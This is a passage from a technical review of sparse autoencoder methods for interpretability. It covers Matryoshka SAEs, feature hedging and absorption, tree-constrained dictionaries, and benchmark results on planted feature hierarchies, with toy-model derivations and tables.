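The nested loss also determines which latent comes first. The short prefix has an error of 0.05 if $p$ comes first and 0.25 if $c$ does. If the diagonal $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ comes first and fires only on child inputs, the prefix misses every input where the parent is alone, and its error is 0.20. The parent therefore comes first here, although this depends on how strong and how common the child is.

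### Results on small trees

Nabeshima and Bussmann first developed Matryoshka SAEs independently, publishing about a week apart in December 2024. Nabeshima tested the idea on the 30-dimensional tree, using random prefixes and 20,000 training steps. The flat SAE's parent latents had sometimes failed to fire when their planted features were active, but in most runs the Matryoshka latents fired whenever the matching planted feature did. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents tended to fire slightly more strongly when a child was present.

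Bussmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on their 20-feature tree. Their activation plots show parent latents that remain active no matter which child is active. The heatmap of cosine similarities has a clear diagonal, with small non-zero values off it.

These plots are good evidence that the nested loss prevents holes in parent latents, but they show less about how reliably training reaches that solution. Nabeshima reported that a small number of latents, usually one, sometimes got stuck in a bad state. A later test included every possible prefix in every batch, so that randomly missing a useful prefix could not be the cause. One of its two runs failed to represent a feature at all, and the better one still had small off-diagonal values. Neither the paper nor the original experiment reports a failure rate or an average score over many runs, so the published heatmaps may show better-than-typical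 results.

Nabeshima at first also reordered the latents at every batch, putting those that contributed most to the reconstruction first. The autoencoder solved the toy model about as often without this step, and Nabeshima was no longer confident that it helped.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the nested loss keeps early features general but does not guarantee that the same features reappear across training runs or sparsity levels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a problem with how Matryoshka SAEs revive latents that never fire. SAEs usually revive these latents with an auxiliary loss, which trains them to reconstruct whatever the full dictionary misses. But a dead latent in a short prefix should help reconstruct what that prefix misses, which is much more. They therefore compute a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, and report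 better results, especially at low L0.

A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't specify which child latent belongs to which parent. Cao and colleagues make this point while accepting that it learns the right parents and children on the toy tree. Its latents are ordered in a single line from general to specific, so the tree has to be inferred from which latents fire together.

### Feature hedging

The off-diagonal values in the heatmaps have a systematic cause. The argument for Matryoshka SAEs depends on a narrow SAE, with only enough latents for the parents, learning the parents' directions correctly. Soon after Nabeshima's results appeared, Chanin tested this by training an SAE with a single latent, which learned a mixture of the parent and its children.

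Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this error in detail in *Feature Hedging*. Their first hierarchical test used the two-feature example, in 50 dimensions with one latent. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

Simple geometry gives the same answer. If a latent has unit direction $d$ and fires at strength $a \cdot d$, it captures $(a \cdot d)^2$ of the input's squared length and leaves the rest as error. Let $d = \cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, c$. The average captured per input is

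$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The pure parent direction captures 0.25 of the available 0.30. The best direction tilts towards the child, with $\tan\theta = 0.236$, and captures 0.262, which cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.038. It has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the parent and 0.23 with the child. The tilt slightly increases the error on the 20% of inputs where the parent fires alone, but reduces it by more on the 5% where both fire.

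A stronger sparsity penalty does not solve this, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the parent. It can help when the features are only correlated. When Chanin and colleagues let the second feature fire on 10% of the inputs without the first, the latent mixed the two at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. The higher penalty discourages mixing here because a mixed latent also fires when only the second feature is present. When the second feature was less likely to fire with the first than without it, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and raising the penalty did not change this. SAEs with two latents recovered both features in these correlated cases even at the low penalty, which is good evidence that having too few latents causes the mixing.

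Even independent features can end up in the decoder bias, the offset that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. In a run with two independent features and one latent, the latent learned the first feature perfectly, but the bias contained the second feature with a length of 0.2, equal to that feature's firing rate. The bias acts like a parent feature that is always on, so any feature without its own latent is in effect its child.

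Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder, and gets worse as the dictionary grows. Hedging instead comes from the reconstruction error, changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Tying the encoder to the decoder therefore doesn't prevent hedging. This fits the report in *Broken Latents* that tied SAEs fail on toy data when they have fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the mixing that occurs when L0 is too low as another form of hedging, caused by too few active latents rather than too few latents in total.

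Training a Matryoshka SAE always rewards some hedging because each short prefix is a narrow SAE, whereas a flat SAE wide enough for every feature has no such incentive. In the two-feature example, the full dictionary's loss penalizes hedging. If the first latent contains some $c$, it adds $c$ to inputs where the parent is alone, and the child's latent cannot remove it without firing at a negative strength. With equal weight on both prefixes and a negligible penalty, the loss is lowest when the cosine similarity between the first latent and the child is 0.12, about half the value for the narrow SAE. The first latent also fires about 12% more strongly when the child is present, as Nabeshima's parent latents did.

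### Two exclusive children

Hedging increases when children account for most of the parent's firings. Chanin's test used a parent that fires on 30% of inputs and two mutually exclusive children, each of which fires with probability 0.4 when the parent does. These are the probabilities in Nabeshima's three-cluster example, so with no bias terms the best single direction is the same mixture, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the parent and 0.36 with each child. When the parent fires, this direction captures an average of 1.34 of the 1.80 units of squared length, compared with 1.00 for the pure parent direction, so training strongly favors the mixture in a narrow SAE.

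Chanin then trained a Matryoshka SAE on the same data, with prefixes of one and three latents. The parent's latent again contained some of both children, and each child's latent contained a negative amount of the other child. The second effect follows from the first. With equal weights and a negligible penalty, the parent's latent should settle at a cosine similarity of 0.89 with $p$ and 0.33 with each child. It fires at 1.21 on an input $p + c_1$, which adds 1.08 of $p$ and 0.39 of each child. To complete the reconstruction, the first child's latent must supply

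$$-0.08\,p + 0.61\,c_1 - 0.39\,c_2$$

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with its own child, −0.54 with the other child, and −0.11 with the parent. Nabeshima had noticed small negative similarities between children and parents in the toy heatmap but could not explain them. The calculation suggests that they arise because the parent's latent overshoots when a child is present.

Chanin chose high firing rates to make the pattern obvious, so the pattern should be weaker in most trees. Every latent in this example fires on exactly the right inputs, so F1 is 1. But MCC is only 0.85, the same as for the fully absorbed dictionary in the two-feature example.

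Errors in an early latent also affect later latents. The negative components in Chanin's example are a small instance of this. *SAE++* (2026), which proposes a competing method, proves in an idealised setting that a wrong early direction counts against every longer prefix that reuses it, while an error in SAE++'s own structure counts only once. The setting treats reconstruction as a projection onto the learned directions and leaves out sparsity, so the theorem doesn't show how large the effect is in a trained SAE.

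### Weighting the nested losses

Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two cancel by giving each prefix its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \left( \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |f_j| \right)$$

They call this a balance Matryoshka SAE. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and putting weight only on the full dictionary gives a flat SAE.

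In the two-feature example, let $\beta$ be the weight on the first latent's prefix, with weight 1 on the full dictionary. If the penalty is negligible, the angle $\theta$ of the first latent satisfies $\tan 2\theta = \beta / (2\beta + 2)$. The last column of the table compares full absorption with the planted dictionary.

| Weight $\beta$ | First latent's similarity with $p$ | First latent's similarity with $c$ | Full absorption lowers the loss if |
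|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat SAE) | 1.00 | 0 | $\lambda > 0$ |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.05 | $\lambda > 0.30$ |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka) | 0.99 | 0.12 | $\lambda > 0.63$ |
| infinite | 0.97 | 0.23 | $\lambda > 1$ |

Reducing $\beta$ steadily reduces hedging, while full absorption lowers the loss only once $\beta$ falls to about $0.6\lambda$. A weak penalty therefore leaves a wide range of $\beta$ with little hedging or absorption. Partial absorption begins at larger $\beta$, because the parent's share of the child's latent is roughly $\lambda(1+\beta)/(2\beta)$ when that share is small.

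The published experiment has four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. A parent fires on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children fires with probability 0.15 when the parent does. The Matryoshka SAE has four latents and a single inner prefix of one latent. Chanin and colleagues trained it on 100 million samples at different values of $\beta$:

- At $\beta = 0$, the parent's encoder had negative components of all three children, which is absorption.
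- With an infinite weight, which they produced by stopping the outer loss from affecting the first latent, the components were positive, which is hedging.
- At $\beta = 0.25$ the two roughly cancelled, and the SAE was nearly perfect.

They started every SAE at the correct solution to keep the latents in the same order and make the plots easy to compare. The experiment therefore shows where the loss pulls an SAE that already has the right answer, but not whether training would find that answer from a random start. They also chose the inner prefix to match the number of parents, and identified the best $\beta$ by comparing the SAE with the true features.

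A single weight can't balance hedging and absorption for every child when the children fire at different rates. With three children firing with probabilities 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the best single weight was about 0.17, and the parent's latent still slightly hedged the most common child and slightly absorbed the rarest. The formulas above suggest that hedging grows with how often the child fires, because including a common child in the parent's latent helps more. Absorption doesn't depend on the child's rate in the same way, because the penalty saved and the error added are both proportional to that rate. A weight that balances a common child is therefore too low for a rare one. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but leave this to future work.

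On Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown, the experiments used five prefixes and set each prefix's weight to a constant multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than a flat SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and a measure of how often concepts split across latents. Spurious correlation removal instead improved at higher multiples, which is puzzling because targeted probe perturbation is supposed to measure much the same thing.

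Bussmann and colleagues had instead recommended equal weights, after finding that weighting each prefix by the number of latents it adds increased absorption on the same model. The two findings are compatible because the weights are very different. With their usual five prefixes, this rule would give the shortest prefix about 6% of the weight of the full dictionary, while a multiple of 0.75 gives it $0.75^4$, or 32%. They also tried stopping the losses of longer prefixes from affecting earlier latents, which in the toy corresponds to the infinite weight. Absorption scores improved at low L0, but sparse probing and spurious correlation removal got worse, as one would expect if the change removed absorption and maximised hedging.

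### A child that is learned before its parent

In the cases so far, the parent's latent came first, but Chanin pointed out that nothing guarantees this order. In his example, a parent fires on 30% of inputs with strength 2, and its child fires on 15% with strength 10. Leaving out the parent adds an expected squared error of $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$, and leaving out the child adds $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. He therefore expected the SAE to learn the child first and merge the parent into it.

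The nested loss supports this prediction. The activation vectors are $2p$ and $2p + 10c$, each on 15% of inputs, and the error of a prefix with one latent depends on which latent it is:

| First latent | Error of the first prefix | L0 of the full dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| parent, direction $p$ | 15 | 0.45 |
| child, direction $c$ | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| merged, direction of $2p + 10c$ | 0.6 | 0.30 |

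The merged latent leaves an error only where the parent $p$ is active without the child, and the full dictionary can complete the reconstruction with a second latent for $p$. That second latent is inactive whenever the child is active, so the parent is fully absorbed. Absorption increases the nested loss in the ordinary two-feature example, but here it reduces that loss, even without a sparsity penalty.

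How strong does the child have to be? Suppose the parent has strength 1, and the child has strength $r$ and fires with probability $\pi$ when the parent does. For each parent firing, a first latent with direction $p$ leaves an average error of $\pi r^2$, and a merged one that fires only on child inputs leaves $1 - \pi$. The merged latent has the lower error when

$$\pi r^2 > 1 - \pi$$

At $\pi = 0.2$, as in the two-feature example, the child must be more than twice as strong as the parent. If their strengths are equal, the child only has to fire in more than half of the parent's firings. The 12-feature data from *A is for Absorption* would meet this condition, since the child fires with probability 0.6 given the parent. Training a Matryoshka SAE with a one-latent prefix on that data would therefore be a direct test.

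Chanin said the case behind the objection might never occur in a real language model, and he did not train an SAE on the example. The small trees don't test it either, because their strengths are all close to 1 and their children are mostly much rarer than their parents. In SynthSAEBench-16k, average strengths are between 4 and 5, so no child is far stronger than its parent.

*HiPACE* states the missing assumption, that the smallest prefix's latent is pinned to the parent's direction, and notes that this needs a further condition. It derives that, under this assumption, a Matryoshka SAE keeps a latent for each child's distinguishing part as long as the penalty $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the size of that part. For two active children with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.25, half the threshold for choosing between one family latent and separate child latents. Pinning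 the parent therefore makes the child latents disappear at a lower penalty. The assumption is at best approximate, because hedging keeps a narrow prefix from learning exactly the parent's direction.

### Where the prefix boundaries fall

The nested loss discourages absorption only if some prefix contains the parent's latent and leaves out the child's. If no prefix boundary separates them, both latents appear in the same terms of the loss, and the incentive to absorb is the same as in a flat SAE. In the two-feature example, a first prefix of two latents would make the Matryoshka SAE equivalent to a flat one.

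With fixed prefixes, the right boundaries depend on a tree that the experimenter normally doesn't know. For example, suppose the data contain two separate trees, each with one parent and several children, and the first prefix has three latents. Two latents can represent the parents, and the third can represent a common child. The child's latent can then absorb its parent without increasing the first prefix's loss, because every prefix contains both latents. If the first prefix has only one latent, it leaves out one of the parents, which then competes with its children for a place in the next prefix. Matching the boundary to the number of parents, as Chanin and colleagues did in their toy model, avoids both problems but requires knowing that number in advance.

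Using more boundaries makes it more likely that one falls in the right place. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found the most absorption with three prefixes, less with five, and slightly less again with ten, but ten prefixes gave worse reconstruction and automated interpretability scores than five. This may be partly because extra boundaries create additional narrow prefixes in which hedging can occur.

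Random prefixes eventually separate every pair of latents, but not equally often. Suppose we draw nine prefix lengths from a Pareto distribution with shape 0.5, cut off at 20 latents, and round them down. On average, about 3.4 prefixes contain the first latent without the second, and the other 6.6, including the full dictionary, contain both, which is equivalent to $\beta \approx 0.5$ for that pair. For the tenth and eleventh latents, only 0.17 prefixes separate the pair and 1.9 contain both, so $\beta$ is about 0.09. If these were the parent and child in the two-feature example, full absorption would lower the loss at any $\lambda$ above 0.13, compared with 0.47 for the first two latents.

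A parent and child deep in the ordering therefore have less protection from absorption than a pair near the front, but also less hedging. Random sampling in effect weights pairs by their position rather than by how often the child fires. This also explains why including every prefix in every batch did not clean up Nabeshima's heatmap. Including every prefix guarantees a boundary between each parent and child, and each boundary adds a narrow prefix in which mixing some of the child into the parent's latent reduces the error.

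## What do dictionaries with a built-in tree recover?

A tree-constrained dictionary, unlike a Matryoshka SAE, has explicit links between parent and child latents that researchers can compare directly with the planted links. They have seldom done so. Results for the main methods come from images, text or language models, and the clearest reported match with planted links comes from a single toy model. For the other methods, the best available evidence is an inference from the training objective about what they would learn on a planted tree.

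### A penalty on whole branches

Dictionaries with a built-in tree are older than SAEs. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) arranged a dictionary's directions in a tree that they fixed before training. An input could use a direction only if it also used all of that direction's ancestors.

They enforce this with a penalty on groups. The group of latent $j$ contains $j$ and all its descendants, and the penalty adds up the size of every group:

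$$\Omega(f) = \sum_{g} \omega_g \lVert f_g \rVert$$

Here $f_g$ is the list of activations in group $g$, and $\omega_g$ is a positive weight. The size of a group is either its Euclidean length or its largest entry. The penalty does not square this size, so it tends to set a whole group to zero at once, just as an L1 penalty does with single numbers. Entire branches therefore switch off together, and the active latents form a connected piece of the tree that includes the root.

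In the two-feature example, suppose that the child's latent sits below the parent's. The groups are {parent, child} and {child}. With the largest-entry version and weights of 1, a child latent firing at strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty for each group. The parent's latent can then fire at any strength up to 1 without adding anything. Silencing it saves nothing, which removes the reason for absorption. The table gives the average penalty per input when the child's latent contains a share $\mu$ of the parent:

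| Penalty | Planted, $\mu = 0$ | Half absorbed, $\mu = 0.5$ | Fully absorbed, $\mu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.271 |
| tree penalty, Euclidean length | 0.321 | 0.317 | 0.341 |
| tree penalty, largest entry | 0.300 | 0.312 | 0.341 |

Full absorption raises both tree penalties. The Euclidean version is lowest at partial absorption, with $\mu$ about 0.31, while the largest-entry version is lowest at the planted dictionary. Jenatton and colleagues used the largest-entry version for their image dictionaries, but describe the choice as arbitrary.

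Their experiments had no planted tree to recover. They tested the method on image denoising, on small patches of natural images, and on text. For the patches, they removed pixels and measured how well a dictionary filled them in. With 90% of the pixels missing, tree-structured dictionaries had a mean squared error of 0.659, against 0.721 for flat ones. With half missing, the gap was much smaller (0.186 against 0.193). They tried 21 balanced trees with three or four levels and chose among them by validation error.

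Better reconstruction doesn't show that images contain such a tree. Jenatton and colleagues say that the learned directions will match whatever tree the penalty imposes, and that dictionary learning has no built-in way to choose the tree's shape. A sensible-looking tree is therefore weak evidence of a real hierarchy, and planted data would be the natural way to measure how often the method produces a false one.

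They also point out that the rule can fail if activations must be non-negative, because that constraint can set a parent to zero while its child stays active. SAE latents are normally non-negative, so an SAE that relied on the penalty alone could break the rule.

### Gates in sparse autoencoders

Tree SAE, by Cao and colleagues, enforces the rule directly. Its latents are divided into layers, and each latent has a parent in some earlier layer or hangs from an imaginary root that is always on. The SAE first computes activations as usual, then applies a gate:

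$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if the parent's gated activation is above zero} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the parent gating of the synthetic generators, applied to latents instead of features.

The training loss is the Matryoshka loss with the layers as prefixes, so it also causes hedging. In the two-feature example, with one latent in each layer, the parent's latent fires on every input where the child does, so the gate never blocks the child's latent. The loss is lowest when the parent's latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the child, the same as in a standard Matryoshka SAE.

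Cao and colleagues offer a proof that the gate and the layered loss together make a parent's direction point towards the child's concept. The proof considers one concept direction that is present on every input, so the parent never fires without the child. If the two latents are perpendicular, the loss in the proof is

$$2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

where $S_p$ and $S_c$ are the similarities of the parent's and child's latents with the concept. This is lowest at $S_p = 1$ and $S_c = 0$, where the parent's latent represents the child's concept alone and the child's latent contributes nothing. The proof allows this outcome. On planted data, inputs with the parent alone would pull the parent's latent back towards $p$, but the proof doesn't cover them.

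With a fixed assignment, many child latents would sit under parents that don't need them. Tree SAE therefore reassigns dead children, which are latents that haven't fired for more than 10 million tokens. Each parent has a capacity, which is the training loss accumulated over the inputs where it fires. The algorithm assigns child latents one at a time to the parent with the highest capacity per child. Halfway through training, it attaches any remaining dead latents to the imaginary root, where no parent gates them. In a four-layer SAE on the language model GPT-2 small, reassignment reduced dead latents to almost zero, while 8% of the third layer stayed dead without it. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a weakness of the method and attribute them to the rigid tree.

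The reassignment rule measures error, which is only loosely related to the number of planted children. Suppose two parents fire equally often. One has a single child that is present on 80% of its firings, and the other has four mutually exclusive children, each present on 20%. Before the SAE has learned any of the children, the two parents have equal capacity. The rule would split five child latents three and two, although the parents have one and four children in the planted tree.

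*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler tree with two levels. A top-level TopK SAE finds general concepts, and each of its latents has a small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents. The small SAE runs only if its top-level latent is active, and it keeps at most one sublatent. The design follows a finding that, in language models, the vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The planted trees have the same additive structure.

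Their loss also has a term for reconstruction from the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1. In the two-feature example, that small weight would reduce the parent's similarity with the child to about 0.02, so there would be little hedging. Absorption would also be small, because their L1 coefficient is only 0.001. Even if that penalty applies to the active latents, the loss is lowest at about $\mu = 0.005$.

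*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains four JumpReLU SAEs of increasing size side by side, without a gate. Each SAE must reconstruct the input on its own, and a latent in one SAE can have a parent in the next smaller one. An extra loss term pushes each parent's output to equal the sum of its children's outputs, and the method occasionally swaps a parent for its children during training. Every 5,000 steps, it reassigns each latent to the parent with the most similar encoder direction, except for the 20% with the lowest similarity, which it leaves unattached.

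This tree has a different meaning. Suppose the smaller SAE has a latent for $p$, and the larger one has two latents, both children of it. On a child input, the children's outputs add up to $p + c$ whether the children are $p$ and $c$ or $p$ and the diagonal. The tree terms in the loss are therefore the same for both pairs, while the larger SAE's L0 penalty is lower for the absorbed pair. The tree would then have a parent "female name" with the children "Lily" and "female name other than Lily". The smaller SAE would still have a complete "female name" latent, so a test that searched all four SAEs could count the parent as recovered.

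All three groups evaluated their SAEs on language models. Cao and colleagues do not report a test on a planted tree, and the other two groups used activations from Gemma 2 2B in their main experiments.

### What a gate rules out

When the child's latent is below the parent's in the tree, the gate prevents full absorption, which would require the diagonal latent to fire while the parent's latent is off. The table compares several small trees on the two-feature data. The L1 column gives the average total activation, with decoder directions of length 1.

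| Root latents | Child latent | Squared error | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $c$ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| $p$ | $c + 0.8p$ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.274 |
| $p$ | $p + c$, parent silent on child inputs | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| $p$ and $p + c$ | none | 0 | 0.25 | 0.271 |
| $p + c$ | $-c$ | 0 | 0.45 | 0.554 |

An L0 penalty no longer rewards absorption in the first two rows, because both latents must fire on a child input whatever the value of $\mu$. A strict limit on active latents doesn't reward it either. If the SAE may use only one latent per input, a flat SAE can switch to the diagonal without losing reconstruction accuracy. A gated SAE can use only the parent's latent, so it behaves like an SAE with a single latent and hedges. The gate stops the parent's latent from silently failing to fire on child inputs, but it introduces a visible reconstruction error and tilts the latent's direction.

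An L1 penalty still favors a parent latent that fires only weakly on child inputs. At $\mu = 0.8$, the parent's latent has a strength of 0.2 on these inputs, which is enough to open the gate. Total activation falls by 0.026, close to the 0.029 reduction that a flat SAE gets by absorbing the parent completely. A JumpReLU threshold limits $\mu$, because the parent's latent must stay above the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 caps $\mu$ at 0.7, which still allows about 80% of the full reduction.

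When feature strengths vary, a weakly active parent latent can cause more error in a gated SAE than in a flat one. If both features' strengths have a standard deviation of 0.05, then at $\mu = 0.9$ the parent's latent drops to zero on about 7% of child inputs. In a flat SAE, the child's latent still reconstructs nearly everything on those inputs, and the average error across child inputs is about 0.0001. In a gated SAE, the child's latent shuts off too, so nothing represents the input, and the average error is about 0.14. At $\mu = 0.8$ the parent's latent almost never reaches zero, so gating adds little error. A hard gate should therefore stop partial absorption somewhat before it is complete, at a point that depends on how much strengths vary.

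The absorbed dictionary is also a valid tree if both latents are roots, as in the fourth row. The gate then has no effect, because neither latent has a parent. The layered loss in Tree SAE discourages this arrangement if the diagonal is in a later layer than $p$, since the first layer would reconstruct nothing on child inputs. If both latents are in the first layer, the loss rewards absorption as much as it does in a flat SAE. Moving dead latents to the imaginary root halfway through training creates more roots, and so more opportunities for this kind of absorption.

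Gating makes the inverted tree in the last row more attractive. Its root fires whenever the parent feature does, and its child latent, with direction $-c$, fires when the child feature is absent. If the child feature has probability $\pi$ when the parent fires, the inverted tree uses $2 - \pi$ latents per parent firing and the planted tree uses $1 + \pi$, so the inverted tree is sparser when $\pi$ is above a half. It is less sparse when $\pi$ is 0.2, as it is here, but in the 12-feature data on which Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, $\pi$ is 0.6 and the inverted tree uses 1.4 latents instead of 1.6. A gated SAE trained on that data might learn a latent for "female name, presumably Lily" with a child latent for "female name but not Lily", though nobody has reported trying this.

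### Do learned links match planted ones?

The gate in a gated SAE lets a child latent fire only when its parent is active, so every link has perfect activation coverage, including false ones. Coverage therefore can't show whether the links match the planted ones.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, compare recovered links directly with planted ones. Their method, the Adaptive Graph Sparse Autoencoder (AG-SAE), allows a latent to have no parent, one parent or several. They report that on a toy model containing all three cases, it recovered every feature's exact set of parents. This standard is stricter than counting correct links one by one, because a child with two parents counts as correct only if the method finds both and adds no others.

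AG-SAE alternates between training the dictionary and choosing parents. A candidate set of parents must be active on nearly all of the child's firings, and the child must reduce the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve. The parents must also resemble the child. With $v_j$ as the vector that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction, the resemblance score is

$$S_{\text{rep}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_c - \sum_{p \in P} v_p \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_c \rVert^2}$$

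where $P$ is the candidate set and both averages are over inputs on which the child fires.

In the two-feature example the planted link fails this test. The child's latent adds $c$ and the parent's adds $p$, which are perpendicular, so the score is $1 - 2/1 = -1$. Having no parent at all scores 0. For a partly absorbed dictionary the score is

$$\frac{(3\mu - 1)(1 - \mu)}{1 + \mu^2}$$

which is positive only when $\mu$ is between 1/3 and 1, and peaks at 0.24 near $\mu = 0.62$. The score therefore favours a child's latent that already contains a good part of its parent. AG-SAE's success on its own toy model probably depends on child features that point partly along their parents, and it might not carry over to the perpendicular features used by Chanin and colleagues or Bussmann and colleagues.

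To repair absorption, AG-SAE also measures how much of each parent's direction lies in the child's direction, then moves that part back to the parent. This would restore $\{p, c\}$ exactly from the absorbed dictionary, but it works only on links the method has already found. Under full absorption, the parent's latent never fires on child inputs, so the link fails the coverage test and the repair never starts. The repair can start under partial absorption, but once it has made the two directions perpendicular, the resemblance score falls to −1 and no longer supports the link. By the published formulas, link-finding and repair conflict on this data. Shen and colleagues add a training loss that rewards resemblance, which may lead to a result somewhere in between.

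Luo and colleagues compared three measures for choosing a latent's parent (encoder similarity, decoder similarity and how often two latents fire together) and found that the choice made little difference on language models. In the two-feature example it would matter a lot. Suppose a smaller SAE has a latent for $p$, and a larger SAE learns the absorbed dictionary with the encoder weights that Chanin and colleagues give. The diagonal latent's encoder points along $c$, so its similarity to the parent's encoder is 0. The similarity between their decoders is 0.71, and the diagonal latent always fires together with the parent. Encoder similarity would therefore miss the link, while the other two measures would probably find it. The measures may agree on language models because real parents and children overlap more than planted ones do.

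Tests of dictionaries with a built-in tree need flat SAEs as a baseline, since some flat SAEs recover a parent and its children without one. *HiPACE* trained flat TopK SAEs on planted families in 64 dimensions, in 16 combinations of family size and strength of the children's distinguishing parts. In 12 of them, the SAE switched between one latent for the family and separate child latents close to where the theory predicts. The other four all had families of 16, and there the SAEs recovered the planted structure, with a parent latent alongside latents for the children's distinguishing parts.

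Peng and colleagues predict that a small flat SAE learns one latent for a whole family, a medium one learns a latent for each combination of parent and child, and a large one learns the parent and the children separately. If they are right, a built-in tree would help mainly at medium sizes. Training flat and gated SAEs of several sizes on the same planted tree would test this.

Plascencia's generator is a difficult test on which plain L1 SAEs never recovered the dictionary, and no tree-constrained SAE has a reported result on it. Plascencia calls the performance of tree-constrained SAEs there an open question that would take little compute to answer, since training 20 SAEs on small batches took less than ten minutes. He also notes that most latents were far from any true feature, which would leave a tree with little to organise.

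### When the imposed tree has the wrong shape

The tree imposed by a dictionary may differ from the planted tree in depth, number of roots and number of children per parent. The resulting errors depend on whether the imposed tree has links that aren't in the data or is missing some that are.

A false link makes a latent miss some of its feature's firings. We can add an unrelated feature $q$ to the two-feature example, where $q$ fires on 5% of inputs independently of the parent, and place its latent below the parent's. The gate is open on a quarter of inputs, so the latent can fire on only a quarter of $q$'s occurrences, for a recall of 0.25. The missed firings add 0.0375 to the average squared error, but precision and coverage remain perfect. The latent still fires on 1.25% of inputs, so it isn't dead, and Tree SAE's reassignment would leave it where it is. Luo and colleagues' method reconsiders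 every latent's parent, so it could correct the mistake.

Training may compensate for a false link by changing the parent. If $p$ and $q$ must share a branch, a root latent that fires for either of them keeps the gate open for both. The dictionary would then contain a general concept that nobody planted. Jenatton and colleagues' remark that directions organise themselves to fit the tree would lead us to expect this.

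Absorption can return when the dictionary's tree lacks a link from the planted tree. Suppose the planted tree has three levels, such as "name", "female name" and "Lily", and the dictionary has only two. The latents for "female name" and "Lily" may then both sit directly below "name". The gate keeps the "name" latent active, but the "Lily" latent can still absorb "female name". A two-level dictionary with one latent per feature always misses some links in SynthSAEBench-16k. Each tree has 84 links over four levels, and the dictionary can represent at most 68 of them, by linking the root to its children and the grandchildren to the great-grandchildren.

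The number of children matters too. In the design by Muchane and colleagues, at most one sublatent per parent can be active, which suits mutually exclusive siblings. If a parent has four children that fire independently, the SAE must either leave some of them out or give each combination its own sublatent. Four children have 15 non-empty combinations, so 16 sublatents are enough to cover them all. The reconstruction could then be perfect even though no sublatent fires every time a particular child does. If a parent has more planted children than sublatents, some of the children would need top-level latents with no link to the parent.

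A feature with two parents doesn't fit in a tree. Bussmann and colleagues found that the links between latents in their Matryoshka SAEs on a language model often gave a latent several parents. Shen and colleagues argue that a method that allows only one parent per latent will leave out necessary links. Tree gating can also lower the recall of a parent's latent. Suppose parents $p_1$ and $p_2$ fire independently on a quarter of inputs each, and a child $c$ fires on 80% of the inputs where both are active, or 5% of all inputs. If the child's latent is below the one for $p_1$, the gate stops it from absorbing $p_1$, but it can still absorb $p_2$. Absorbing $p_2$ uses one fewer active latent on each input where $c$ fires, and lowers the recall of the latent for $p_2$ to 0.8.

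The older tree penalty has the same gap, which closes if the child shares a group with each parent. When the child is grouped with only one parent, the largest-entry version gives the planted dictionary a penalty of 3 on a child input, and absorbing $p_2$ lowers it to 2.83. With groups for both parents, the planted penalty is still 3, but absorbing $p_2$ raises it to 4.24. These groups no longer form a tree, because they overlap without one containing the other. According to *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011), this makes the optimisation harder, though still efficient for the largest-entry version.

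## Do the results hold with thousands of features in superposition?

The ranking from the small trees mostly holds on SynthSAEBench-16k, which plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Matryoshka SAEs again recover the features better than flat SAEs, but no SAE comes close to a clean dictionary. A separate test with more crowded features gave much worse results.

### The main comparison

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, along with matching pursuit SAEs, which the next section discusses. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and was trained on 200 million activation vectors. They trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reached the target.

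The table gives scores at an L0 of 25, the suitable target for SAEs of this width, and at 20, where some SAEs do better.

| SAE | L0 | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 25 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 25 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 25 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| L1 | 25 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
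| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.860 | 0.746 | 0.987 | 0.770 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.824 | 0.743 | 0.978 | 0.791 |
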